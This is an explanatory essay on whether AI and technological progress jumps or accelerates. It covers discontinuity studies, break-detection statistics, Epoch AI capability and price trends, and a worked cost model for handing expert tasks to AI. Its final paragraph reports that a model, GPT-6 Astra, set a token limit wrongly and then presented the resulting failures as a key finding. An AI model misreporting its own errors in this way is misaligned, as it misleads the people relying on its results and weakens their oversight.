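Here c and d are constants chosen to fit the data. As the years pass, the bottom of the fraction shrinks towards zero, so tonnage grows faster and faster and becomes infinite in about 1869. This curve shows no jumps of more than ten years. Warrior is nine years early, and no ship launched in 1860 could be much earlier than that, since the curve reaches every tonnage by about 1869.

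The Great Eastern, a civilian ship launched in 1858, is 416 years early on the exponential curve and 11 years early on the hyperbola. The hyperbola rises to infinity in 1869, so it would soon have been a terrible forecast, but someone looking at the data in 1855 could not have known when it would fail. Sempere's *Discontinuous progress in technological trends* gives a figure that doesn't require a curve. Nobody built a longer passenger ship until 1899, so by length the Great Eastern was 41 years early, though nobody could have known that figure until the longer ship was built.

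Sempere also measured records for the fastest trip around the Earth, both by time saved and by the logarithm of the time. On the logarithmic measure, every halving counts equally.

| Year | New way of travelling | Years early, by time saved | Years early, by logarithm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1870 | Liners and trains | 740 | 1,986 |
| 1931 | Aircraft | 11 | 40.5 |
| 1961 | Yuri Gagarin's spacecraft | 1 | 27.5 |

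Measured by time saved, the first human spaceflight was only slightly ahead of the earlier trend. But that trend would soon have predicted negative travel times, which is the same problem as the beam calculation that reaches zero.

Trends that are hard to extrapolate seem to have more jumps. Grace reports that AI Impacts treated ten trends as linear at some points and exponential at others, and all ten had jumps. The 20 trends that kept one shape throughout were about half as likely to have one. Some of the 88 jumps may therefore reflect a poor choice of curve.

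The spacing of the data matters too. In the invented change-of-slope series, where a cost that had been falling by 15% a year starts to halve every year, each halving comes 3.3 years early. After four years, the cost is 13 years ahead of the old trend. AI Impacts' method would record no discontinuity if the series had yearly prices, but a 13-year discontinuity if it had one price every four years. Land speed records are a real example. Progress rose from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour per year around the arrival of jet-propelled cars, yet AI Impacts found no jump of more than ten years when it compared each record with a single line through all the earlier ones.

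### How likely jumps are in AI

AI Impacts had seen no argument that convinced it that a large discontinuity is more likely in AI than in technology in general, where the rate is low, but it considers the question open. The two AI trends in its historical search were the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018 and error rates in an image-recognition contest from 2010 to 2012. Neither trend had a jump of more than ten years of earlier progress, and neither covers AI that can do professional work.

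One reason to expect a jump is that intelligence might depend on a single simple idea, so finding it would bring most of the progress at once. AI Impacts replies that people have invented many simple things and jumps are still rare. A related argument is that human brains differ only modestly from those of other apes, yet humans have achieved enormously more. The reply is that evolution wasn't selecting for the things humans turned out to be good at. If it had been, apes with smaller brains might have done the same things somewhat worse. AI developers aim directly at useful work, so weaker but useful systems should come first.

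Software is also cheap to copy, so once one AI system can do an engineer's calculations, thousands of copies can. AI Impacts points out that this is true of all software, and that each copy of a new program usually replaces a slightly worse one. That reply holds only if a slightly worse program was already doing the job. If inspectors rejected everything the previous tool produced, the copies would replace engineers, and the cost of the calculations could fall a long way at once.

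A machine that replaces a person must be good enough at every part of the job, and by then it may be far better than the person at some parts. AI Impacts argues that people can use a machine for the parts it does well before it can do the rest, which spreads the gain over time. An engineer could use a tool to add up loads years before trusting it to choose a beam. The group concedes that this doesn't work for every skill, since a human driver can't make use of the speed of a computer that can't drive safely.

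The first non-stop transatlantic flight, in 1919, shows how such a requirement can cause a jump. Aircraft had been getting faster for years, but their speed didn't affect the record for crossing the ocean until they could fly about 1,600 miles. Once they could, the record moved 351 years ahead of the trend set by ships. Grace estimates that if the Wright brothers' aircraft of 1903 had been able to cross at its top speed, it would have been only about six years ahead of that trend. The cost of expert work could jump ahead of its trend in the same way if AI prices fell for years before the quality became acceptable. Someone tracking both price and quality might see the jump coming, as Grace thinks was possible with intercontinental missiles.

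AI might also speed up its own development, with each improvement making the next one easier. AI Impacts says this could look like a discontinuity from outside but would not strictly be one, since each step would be only a little faster than the last. It also objects that feedback loops are common and very rarely run fast or far enough to dominate everything else. That is a reason to ask for evidence about this particular loop, but it doesn't show that the loop is weak.

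### Jumps caused by a surge in spending

A jump can come from increased spending as well as from new ideas. The Manhattan Project, which built the first nuclear weapons, cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, presumably far more than earlier research on explosives.

Commenters on *a prior for technological discontinuities* disagreed about whether something similar could happen in AI. Sempere had suggested that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, was perhaps a discontinuity. It was about ten times the size of the largest earlier model. One commenter replied that GPT-3 predicted text about as well as expected from known scaling laws, which are formulas relating a model's performance to the resources used to train it. Any jump was in spending, which is easier to forecast than a new idea.

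Another commenter objected that several of AI Impacts' historical jumps came from spending, and that nobody had ruled out a secret Manhattan Project for AI. The commenter added that a model could be on trend at predicting text and still jump at something that matters more, such as writing code. The first commenter agreed that the argument from scaling laws didn't cover those other abilities, but thought a large jump in spending was hardly feasible. A secret project might cost $1 trillion, while the largest projects of the time cost about $100 million. At the rate AI computing was then growing, that 10,000-fold increase would have put the project slightly less than four years ahead of the trend.

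Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list of findings from a research group that tracks AI, reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. That is close to $40 billion a year, up from $433 million in 2023. Anthropic's spending on computing is growing 4-fold a year and OpenAI's 3-fold. At Anthropic's rate, an overnight rise from $40 billion to $1 trillion a year would equal only about 2.3 years of growth.

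By AI Impacts' cut-offs, even a 25-fold surge in spending would not count as a jump, mostly because spending already quadruples every year and the surge would put it only 2.3 years ahead of trend. But that figure is a poor guide to how much the surge would change what AI can do. If the extra money made a tool's beam calculations acceptable to inspectors for the first time, the cost of expert work could fall to a level that its own, much slower trend would have taken decades to reach.

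## Telling a real break from noise

A cost can fall well below its trend in one year without any change in how the work gets done. Suppose three engineers in a town charge $300, $350 and $550 for a beam calculation, an average of $400. If the most expensive one retires, the average drops to $325. That is a fall of about 19%, compared with a usual 15% a year, even though nobody has cut their price. Whether the fall is surprising depends on how much the average normally varies.

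### How far a cost usually strays

J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond, who study technological change, built a model of this in *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?* (2016) and tested it on historical data for 66 technologies. They treat the logarithm of a cost as a random walk with drift:

ln(cost this year) = ln(cost last year) + drift + shock

The drift is the average yearly change, about −0.16 for a cost that falls 15% a year. The shock is a random number that averages zero and has a standard deviation (typical size) of K. The model doesn't pull the cost back to a fixed line, so if a calculation happens to be 10% cheaper than expected this year, next year's fall starts from that lower price.

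A forecast made τ years ahead, with a drift estimated from m past yearly changes, has an error with this variance:

K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The τ term reflects the new shock that arrives each year and adds to the earlier ones. Estimating the drift from a short history also makes it slightly wrong, and the τ²/m term is included because the forecaster repeats that error every year. Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by making forecasts from past dates and comparing them with what happened. Once they scaled the errors by each technology's own K, the spread of errors was much the same across very different technologies. Their full model also lets part of one year's shock carry over into the next, which widens the range.

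Suppose the beam calculation costs $400 now and has been falling by 15% a year. The simple version of the model gives these 95% ranges around forecasts of $340 for next year and $177 in five years:

| Typical yearly shock | Past yearly changes | Next year | In five years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 10 | $268 to $431 | $96 to $330 |
| 10% | 4 | $238 to $485 | $61 to $516 |
| 30% | 10 | $167 to $693 | $28 to $1,138 |

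A price of $200 next year would be surprising if shocks are usually about 10%, but not if they are usually about 30%. A price of $68 would be surprising in every row. If the cost kept halving every year, it would reach $50 in year 3, below even the noisy series' range for that year, which starts at $64. So noise can hide a change of slope this big for only a couple of years.

Even when nothing unusual is happening, a task's cost will land outside its 95% range about one year in twenty. Someone who follows the cost of 100 expert tasks should therefore expect about five such results a year, including two or three below the range, which people will write articles about.

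### Testing for a jump and a change of slope

A single regression can look for both kinds of break:

ln(cost) = a + b × t + c × after + d × after × (t − t₀) + error

t is time, and t₀ is the date of the possible break. The term "after" equals 0 before that date and 1 from then on. The old trend has level a and slope b, while c measures a jump and d measures a change in slope. If t₀ is the correct date, a cost that drops to a fifth of its trend value and then resumes falling at the old rate has c = −1.61 and d = 0. A cost that goes from falling 15% a year to halving every year has c = 0 and d = −0.53.

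Adding c and d always makes the line fit at least as well, so the test is whether the errors shrink by more than chance would explain. If the city changed its inspection rules on a known day, an analyst can set t₀ to that day and run a Chow test.

Analysts usually don't know the date of a break in advance, so they test many dates and keep the one that fits best. This raises the risk of a false alarm. Ten independent tests, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, have a 40% risk of at least one. Tests at neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the true risk is lower than that, but still well above 5%. The econometrician Donald Andrews derived a correction in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point* (1993). When testing for a shift in one coefficient, the test statistic must exceed nearly 9, instead of about 3.8, if the break could lie anywhere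 in the middle 70% of the data. The higher threshold also applies when an analyst notices a bend in a chart and tests only that date, because looking over the chart was a search for the date.

These tests usually assume that each error is independent of the one before. In a random walk, one chance drop lowers every later price, and a test that assumes independence will count each of those prices as fresh evidence of a break.

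Short series cause the opposite problem, low power, which means a poor chance of detecting a real break. With yearly prices and independent errors, a slope fitted to ten prices is about four times as precise as one fitted to four. With only two prices after the break, c and d can fit both exactly, so we can't tell from those prices whether the cost jumped, changed slope or had two odd years.

### Four measures of AI ability

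The most careful work of this kind on recent AI looks at ability, not cost. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, uses four measures:

- the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single scale of model ability built from many benchmarks, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150
- the logarithm of the "time horizon" estimated by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems (the time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time)
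- an index of several mathematics benchmarks
- an index based on WeirdML V2, a coding benchmark that allows five attempts and no outside tools

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each. One was a straight line, and another was a line with at most one break, at a date the fitting method chose. A third used two separate lines, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and one for all other models. The other five bent upwards smoothly, ranging from a slight logarithmic bend to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date.

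A flexible curve can match the past closely and still forecast badly, so Epoch AI scored the curves on data that had not been used to fit them. For the ECI, it started with models released up to June 2024, fitted each curve and measured how far off its predictions were. Then it added one more model and repeated the process. The main score was the average error over the following six months. The broad results stayed the same under four ways of preparing the data, including one that used only the big AI companies' main numbered releases.

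The two separate lines did best overall on the ECI, time horizons and mathematics. Reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. But on each measure taken alone, several of the smooth curves did about as well. So there is much better evidence that progress sped up than that it did so all at once.

WeirdML scores showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted them best. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which converts results on the benchmark into lengths of human work, also reports that one curve fits the data remarkably well from June 2023 to February 2026. Epoch AI suggests that companies have not aimed their recent training at a setting as restricted as WeirdML's. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so its test could easily have missed a break.

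The three measures that did speed up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically. That suits reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Since the three measures test similar skills in many of the same models, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent results would be. It is also weak evidence about expert work that only another expert can check. A tool might get much better at the arithmetic in a beam calculation without getting better at noticing that the homeowner's drawing has the wall in the wrong place.

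### Why the same acceleration has two dates

Epoch AI looked for a break in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), using models released up to December 2025 and without assuming a date. It fitted two connected lines to the 17 points at which the best score rose, trying 5,000 dates for where the lines met. The lines fit best when they met on 8 April 2024. In September 2026, Epoch AI published a newer analysis that instead splits the record-setting models by type.

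| | Search for a date | Split by type |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First data | December 2021 | March 2023 |
| Earlier slope, points a year | 8.3 | 6.4 |
| Later slope, points a year | 15.5 | 14.2 |
| Faster trend begins | April 2024 | September 2024 |
| Allows a jump | No | Yes |

OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview, in September 2024. It seems odd that the acceleration started five months before the release of the models that supposedly caused it.

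Most of the oddity probably comes from requiring the lines to meet. In the newer analysis, the reasoning line starts 4.7 points above the old one, and the gap widens by 7.8 points a year. Extended backwards, the reasoning line crosses the old line in early February 2024, about seven months before any of its models existed. A method that doesn't allow jumps must account for the 4.7 points some other way, and it can do that by starting the steeper line too early.

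Epoch AI's 90% range for the date of the break runs from March 2023 to August 2024, ending before the first reasoning models came out. The range accounts for random noise in the data, but not for the possibility that two joined lines are the wrong model of the trend.

The starting point also changes the slopes. In the older dataset, the record rose by about 7 points between GPT-3.5 in March 2022 and GPT-4 a year later, and then by less than 1 point in almost a year. An analysis that starts with GPT-4 leaves out the fast first year, so its early slope is lower and the later acceleration looks larger.

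The exact date of 8 April might make even the older analysis seem more decisive than it was. The data favoured the two-line model over a single line by a Bayes factor of 5.7, which means they multiplied the odds in its favour by 5.7. That is decent but not overwhelming evidence. When Epoch AI resampled the data 2,000 times, the single line still did better on the stricter of two criteria in about a fifth of the samples. The analysis also didn't test a smoothly accelerating curve, which the April study later did.

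### How early was o1-mini?

In Epoch AI's September data, o1-mini, the first reasoning model to take the record, scores 136.6. On the day of its release, the non-reasoning trend stood at about 132.6 and was rising by 6.4 points a year, so o1-mini reached its score roughly seven and a half months ahead of the trend. That score was still within the trend's 90% range for the next model, about 127 to 138, so by that test o1-mini was only a good result on the old trend.

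However, Epoch AI fitted that trend to ten models, five of which came out after o1-mini, so nobody could have drawn the same line in September 2024. Using the same scores, a straight line through the five earlier record-holders rises by only 2.3 points a year, and o1-mini arrived more than three years ahead of it. A line through only the four records set between February and June 2024, which leaves out GPT-4, rises by 11.5 points a year, and o1-mini arrived about four months ahead of it. A forecaster at the time had no good way to choose between those two lines.

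Later reasoning models settle the matter better than o1-mini can:

| Model | Released | ECI | Old trend | Years early |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 132.6 | 0.6 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 134.3 | 1.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 138.4 | 1.8 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 143.7 | 2.9 |

OpenAI's o1 was already outside the old trend's 90% range, which topped out at about 139 that month. The old-trend figures for GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5 are extrapolations, since the last model on that trend was GPT-4.5, in February 2025. By June 2026, the two trend lines were 18 points apart. The original jump accounts for less than 5 of those points and the steeper slope for the rest, so checking only whether o1-mini was a discontinuity would have missed most of the change.

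### Whose trend broke?

A record can also speed up because one company starts improving faster. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist separated the ECI by company and found that the 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI, which overtook its rivals and became the frontier for a while. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their slope also roughly doubled.

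The later break has two competing explanations. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes a METR investigation which found that Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the year before. METR's investigators think that AI doing AI research is probably the main reason the faster pace has continued, but the public version of their report omits the evidence for this. nostalgebraist asks why the faster pace isn't simply the speed-up from reasoning training, which would have reached Anthropic a year after it reached OpenAI.

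The shape of Anthropic's break is also in doubt. The forum user dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump with Mythos, a larger kind of Anthropic model, fits quite well if the slope afterwards is 1.63 times the earlier one. METR had argued only against a jump with no change of slope. With so few models on the chart, it is hard to tell a doubled slope from a jump with a smaller change of slope, though the two lead to quite different forecasts for 2027.

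### A newer bend, in pretraining loss

In pretraining, the first stage of a language model's training, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Pretraining loss measures how badly it does this on text it hasn't seen. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The loss on "chocolate" is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that word after the first three. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69, and 25% gives 1.39. The pretraining loss is the average over all the tokens.

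In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published figures for 13 of the company's models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same set of OpenAI's own code (Pachocki, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), published by METR two days later, fitted two line segments to these figures. It found that loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. This means that the probability a model typically gives to the right token grew by about 2% a year before the change and at a rate of about 17% a year after it.

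The steeper line rests on nine months of releases. A LessWrong user, gw (2026), offers a mundane explanation in *gw's Shortform*. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model finished around March 2026 as two years of research arriving at once. OpenAI could then have used computing power it already had for several larger training runs in quick succession. The data so far fit this explanation, but they also fit the possibility that AI is now speeding up the research itself. If gw is right, part of the steep stretch is catching up, and the line should flatten once the backlog is gone. If AI is speeding up the research, the slope may last or get steeper.

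The measurements might also exaggerate the bend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, raises the concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into tokens, introduced with GPT-4o in 2024. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so an uncorrected change would make progress before 2026 look slower than it was and inflate the factor of seven. But that change wouldn't explain why loss started falling quickly two years later. Mowshowitz also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits its test set is small.

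Loss and the ECI did not bend at the same time. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and OpenAI's later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that doesn't affect loss, as Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. The 2024 acceleration therefore barely shows up in loss. The 2026 bend had not shown up in the ECI record by mid-August, six months after METR's break date. The record was still 162.5, about two points below the 14-points-a-year trend and well within its usual scatter.

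## How a smooth fall in price can make a task suddenly worth handing to AI

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) does not include the cost of running a model. If a model needs $1,000 of computing to produce a beam calculation that an engineer does for $400, and the price of running the model falls tenfold a year, the model will be cheaper than the engineer in about five months, without any change in what AI can do.

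### How fast a given ability gets cheaper

*The Price of Progress* tracks what it cost to run AI models on three benchmarks between April 2024 and November 2025. One covers PhD-level science, one competition mathematics and one software engineering. For each model, the paper multiplies the number of tokens used by the lowest price any provider charged for them. It then drops every model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and price, and fits this equation to the rest:

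log(cost of running the benchmark) = β₀ + β₁ × score + β₂ × time

Here β₂ is the rate at which the cost changes for a fixed score. The estimates are a 5.3-fold fall a year in science and an 11.7-fold fall in mathematics, which the paper rounds to 5- to 10-fold overall. The software estimate is a 4.7-fold fall, but it is based on only 13 data points and is also consistent with a rise in cost.

The fall could come from better algorithms, cheaper hardware or thinner profit margins. To separate these, *The Price of Progress* looks at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Competition should keep their price close to the cost of running them, so further falls should mostly reflect better algorithms and hardware. In mathematics, the open-weight price fell 4.7-fold a year. Hardware accounts for a factor of about 1.4, since the same computing performance gets about 30% cheaper each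 year, which leaves 3.3 for algorithms. The overall price fell 11.7-fold a year, and the remaining factor of 2.5 would be competition. In science, the same method gives 3.2 for algorithms, 1.4 for hardware and only about 1.2 for competition.

This split is approximate. If OpenAI had a better algorithm that no open-weight developer knew about, the method would count the savings from it as a fall in margins.

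Epoch AI's more recent estimate is higher. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, looked for the cheapest way to reach given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. The price fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. Some falls were faster. In January 2025, a model that scored 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another model matched that score for 0.04 cents a question, a fall of about 80-fold a year.

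The price of an ability falls fastest when the ability is new. Just after a model first reaches a given level of performance, the price of that performance falls at a rate of 75-fold a year, and two years later the rate is 4.7-fold a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability, until competition and better technology bring the price down. One of their readers, Nils Lehr, objects that investors are covering AI companies' losses, so subsidies may explain part of the fall.

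These estimates all track the best-value offer at a given moment. Prices across the whole market have fallen much less. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) adjusts list prices for ability, speed and a few other features, while Zhu's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) adjusts them for ability alone.

| What the figure follows | Source | Fall in a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
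| Cheapest way to reach a given score | Roodman and Bye | 92% |
| Cheapest way to reach a given score | *The Price of Progress* | 80% to 90% |
| List prices, adjusted for quality | *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* | 71% |
| List prices, adjusted for quality | Zhu | 40% |
| Average price buyers paid | *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* | 17% |
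| List prices of models already on sale | Zhu | 7% |

The average price paid fell by only 17%, presumably because many buyers moved to better models instead of paying less for the same ability. The fall in the last row is small because companies rarely cut the price of an existing model. They release a new one that does more for similar money, so quality-adjusted prices fall in steps and look smooth only over a few years. Zhu finds that half of the fall between January 2025 and July 2026 came in two months, February and September 2025, and that none came from January to July 2026.

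Zhu also tried to measure the quality-adjusted price of a completed task and could not establish that it had fallen. This is weak evidence against Epoch AI's estimate, because Zhu applied token counts from a single measurement in mid-2026 to all earlier months, and Zhu's data cover only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest prices in Epoch AI's data.

### Why the newest abilities cost more

Over the same period, the cost of running the best available model on the three benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year, according to *The Price of Progress*. Better models tend to be larger and to reason for longer. If computing gets ten times cheaper but a slightly higher score takes a hundred times as much computing, the new record costs ten times as much as the old one. In an extreme case from late 2024, OpenAI spent about $3,000 a task to run its o3 model on ARC-AGI, a benchmark of visual puzzles.

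The cost of reaching a given score can fall while the cost of reaching the highest score increases, because the highest score keeps rising. On the science benchmark, much of the progress came from spending more. Among the best-value models, scores rose only about half as fast once the paper held cost constant. In mathematics and software, the difference was much smaller.

An expert task that AI has only just become able to do is therefore likely to be expensive at first but quickly become cheap. Suppose the first acceptable beam calculation takes $5,000 of computing. At the 75-fold yearly rate for new abilities, the price would fall to about $400 after seven months. For work that older models already do well, the newest model may never be worth buying. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, write that Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest models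 on sale in November 2026, is already not worth paying for on many tasks.

### What cheap AI does to the $400 task

Suppose a builder runs an AI tool once, pays someone to check the result, and hires an engineer to do the calculation from scratch if the result fails the check. On average this costs:

expected cost = c + v + (1 − p) × H

Here c is the cost of running the tool, v is the cost of checking, p is the probability that the result is acceptable, and H is the engineer's price.

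If v is $60, p is 0.7 and H is $400, the builder still has to pay the engineer three times in ten, which adds $120 to the average job. With the $60 check, the calculation costs $180 plus c on average, so using the tool saves money once c is below $220. In general, it saves money when c is less than pH − v.

The table shows what happens if c falls 13-fold a year and passes $220 in year 0.

| Year | Running cost | Expected cost with AI | Cost of the cheaper option |
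| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −1 | $2,860 | $3,040 | $400 |
| 0 | $220 | $400 | $400 |
| 1 | $17 | $197 | $197 |
| 2 | $1.30 | $181 | $181 |
| 3 | 10 cents | $180 | $180 |

The running cost falls at the same rate throughout. The builder's cost doesn't change at first, then halves within a year and stops falling. About half of the eventual saving comes in the first three months after the tool starts to save money. Someone who saw only the last column might conclude that a breakthrough happened in year 0, but the running cost had only passed a threshold while following its usual trend. Builders with exactly these costs would all switch at once, though real users differ.

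A thousandfold fall in the running cost, from $220 to 22 cents, lowers the cost of an acceptable calculation from $400 to about $180, a little less than half. The other $180 would remain even if the tool were free, so further falls in AI prices can save at most 22 cents per calculation.

Better results are worth much more. If p rises from 0.7 to 0.95, the engineer has to redo only one job in twenty, and the cost with a free tool drops from $180 to $80. The tool would also become worth using sooner, once its running cost fell below $320. Checking accounts for $60 of the remaining $80, so halving the cost of checking would then save the builder more than eliminating failures. A tool with a success rate below 15% isn't worth using at any price, because the check costs more than the engineer's work it saves.

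The formula assumes that the builder gives up on the tool after one failure. If each new attempt had an independent 70% chance of success, the builder could keep trying, and using a free tool would cost $86 on average, since it would take 1 ÷ 0.7 attempts with a $60 check each time. But a tool that misreads the drawing once may well misread it again, so the true figure probably lies between $86 and $180.

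It also assumes that the check catches every mistake. Suppose the check misses one bad calculation in fifty, and each missed mistake costs $50,000 to fix. At p = 0.7, this adds about $300 to the average job (0.3 × 0.02 × $50,000), and the builder is better off with the engineer even if the tool is free. At p = 0.95, it adds only $50. Engineers make mistakes too, so a fair comparison would include only the tool's extra mistakes, but the success rate still matters more when missed mistakes are expensive.

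A reader of Roodman and Bye, commenting as Mira, expects the cost of a completed, checkable task to fall much more slowly than 13-fold a year. In the formula, only c falls 13-fold a year.

### Do success rates rise all at once?

METR's time-horizon tests, which cover software and research tasks lasting from seconds to several hours, show AI's success rate falling steeply as tasks get longer. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues at MIT FutureTech, 2026) looked for the same pattern in a much wider range of work.

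The researchers started from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do in each occupation, and used GPT-4 to pick out tasks where a language model might save at least 10% of the time. They collected 12,078 examples of 6,648 tasks and gave each example to five of 41 models. People with experience of the work supplied more than 60,000 ratings of the answers, from 1 to 9, where 7 meant that a manager would accept the answer without edits. 60% of the answers reached that level, about 50% were at least as good as an average worker's, and 27% were better.

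To compare this with METR's results, Mertens and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to both sets of data:

log-odds of success = α + β × log₁₀(task length)

The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), and the task length is the time a person would need. The slope β was −0.27 for the MIT tasks and −1.08 for METR's, which is four times as steep. The table shows what those slopes imply for a model that succeeds 60% of the time on some task.

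| Length compared with that task | Success on METR's slope | Success on the MIT slope |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One tenth | 82% | 66% |
| The same | 60% | 60% |
| Ten times | 34% | 53% |
| A hundred times | 15% | 47% |

On the MIT slope, making a task ten times as long lowers the success rate by only 6.6 percentage points. Mertens and colleagues call this a "rising tide", because success rates rise a little at every task length as models improve. They call the steep pattern "crashing waves", because as models improve, they quickly go from failing most tasks of a certain length to completing most of them. In their data, newer models raised success rates by similar amounts at every length. On tasks that take a person an hour and a half, the best models' success rate rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to more than 70% in the third quarter of 2025.

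How fast the cost of a task falls depends heavily on the slope. Mertens and colleagues estimate that the length of task models can do at a given success rate doubles every 2.7 months. If this doubling time held on both slopes, a task would take almost eight years to go from 20% to 80% success on the MIT slope, but less than two on METR's. In either case, the cost of the beam calculation with a free tool would fall from $380 to $140 over that period.

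Even if success on each task rises slowly, many tasks can cross a pass mark close together. With a doubling time of 2.7 months, a ten-hour task reaches any given success rate about nine months after an otherwise similar one-hour task, whichever slope is right. An employer who hands over work once models succeed 70% of the time could see everything from five-minute to day-long tasks qualify within two years. The doubling time is short partly because the curve is flat, so even a small rise in success corresponds to a large increase in task length. For this reason, Mertens and colleagues prefer to measure progress by the yearly gain in success rates, which was 8 to 10 percentage points.

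It isn't clear why the two slopes differ so much. Leaving out METR's shortest tasks changes its slope only to −0.99. Errors in the MIT raters' estimates of task length would flatten the curve, but the estimates would typically have to be off by a factor of 5.5 to explain the gap. Mertens and colleagues think the kind of task may matter more. One bug can make a program fail, while a memo with a weak paragraph may still be good enough. But subject matter alone doesn't explain the gap, because the slope for computer and mathematical occupations in their data was only −0.29. In architecture and engineering, the group closest to the beam calculation, the slope was −0.34, and models produced an acceptable answer 55% of the time.

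The survey's design may be part of the reason. Every prompt contained all the information the task required, but many tasks take a long time because somebody has to find that information or work through a pile of files. Leaving out this work would make long tasks look easier than they are and flatten the curve. Models also had to answer in 700 words or fewer. According to Mertens and colleagues, this limit would if anything have hurt performance on long tasks and made the curve steeper, and most answers were well below it.

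GPT-4's screening also favoured tasks that suit language models, so the 60% success rate doesn't apply to work in general. The newest models in the study date from late 2025. Mertens and colleagues project that if progress continues at the pace they measured, the best models will do most of these tasks acceptably 88% to 97% of the time by 2030. At those success rates, the beam calculation would cost $72 to $108 with a free tool. They treat this as a fast scenario, since growth in computing may slow. But their data end before OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall faster in early 2026, so progress could also be faster than they project.

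### When a pass mark makes smooth gains look abrupt

Researchers had an earlier version of this argument about "emergent abilities". As Mertens and colleagues recount, Ganguli, Wei and others argued in 2022 that some abilities appear abruptly as models get larger and are hard to predict from smaller ones. In 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues replied that some of the apparent jumps came from how researchers scored the tests. A test that gives credit only for a perfect answer can show no improvement for years while a model steadily makes fewer mistakes.

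Suppose a beam calculation has 20 steps, the tool gets each one right with the same probability, and the inspector rejects any calculation with a mistake. The costs below use the same formula and assume that the tool is free and each check costs $60.

| Steps the tool gets right | Calculations with no mistakes | Expected cost with AI | Cost of the cheaper option |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 1% | $455 | $400 |
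| 90% | 12% | $411 | $400 |
| 95% | 36% | $317 | $317 |
| 99% | 82% | $133 | $133 |

The first half of the improvement, from 80% to 90%, saves the builder nothing, while the second half cuts the cost by two thirds. A forecaster who measured individual steps could have predicted this, which supports Schaeffer's side of the dispute. But the builder can't use a calculation that is 90% right if the inspector won't accept it, so the sudden change is real for the builder even if a smoother measure shows gradual improvement.

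Scores also rise more abruptly on some benchmarks than on others as models improve. Epoch AI plots the expected score on each benchmark against the ECI, its index of general capability, and the curves are S-shaped. Where a curve is steep, a small rise in general ability can take models from failing most of the questions to answering most of them correctly. A sudden rise on one such benchmark is therefore poor evidence of a jump in general ability.

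### Epoch AI's test on its own work

In October 2026, Epoch AI published a test of whether models can meet an employer's pass mark. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, it gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its own work, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles, and judged the results by the standards it applies to its staff. Unlike in the MIT survey, the models had to gather context and use tools.

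The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of those requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Epoch AI would have rejected the work or sent it back for revision if an employee had submitted it. In November, Epoch AI tested six models, including the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest ECI scores. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met Epoch AI's standard for employees.

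The October score of 65% was the share of requirements that the work met. The chance of getting work that needs no correction, p, was far lower. But if an engineer could check a free tool's beam calculation for $60 and repair it for $200, the job would cost $260 even if the tool never got everything right.

Some flaws, however, take the time of someone who understands the experiment to find. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit too low for the models it was evaluating, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models, and Hong and colleagues had to recognise that they came from a mistake in the set-up.

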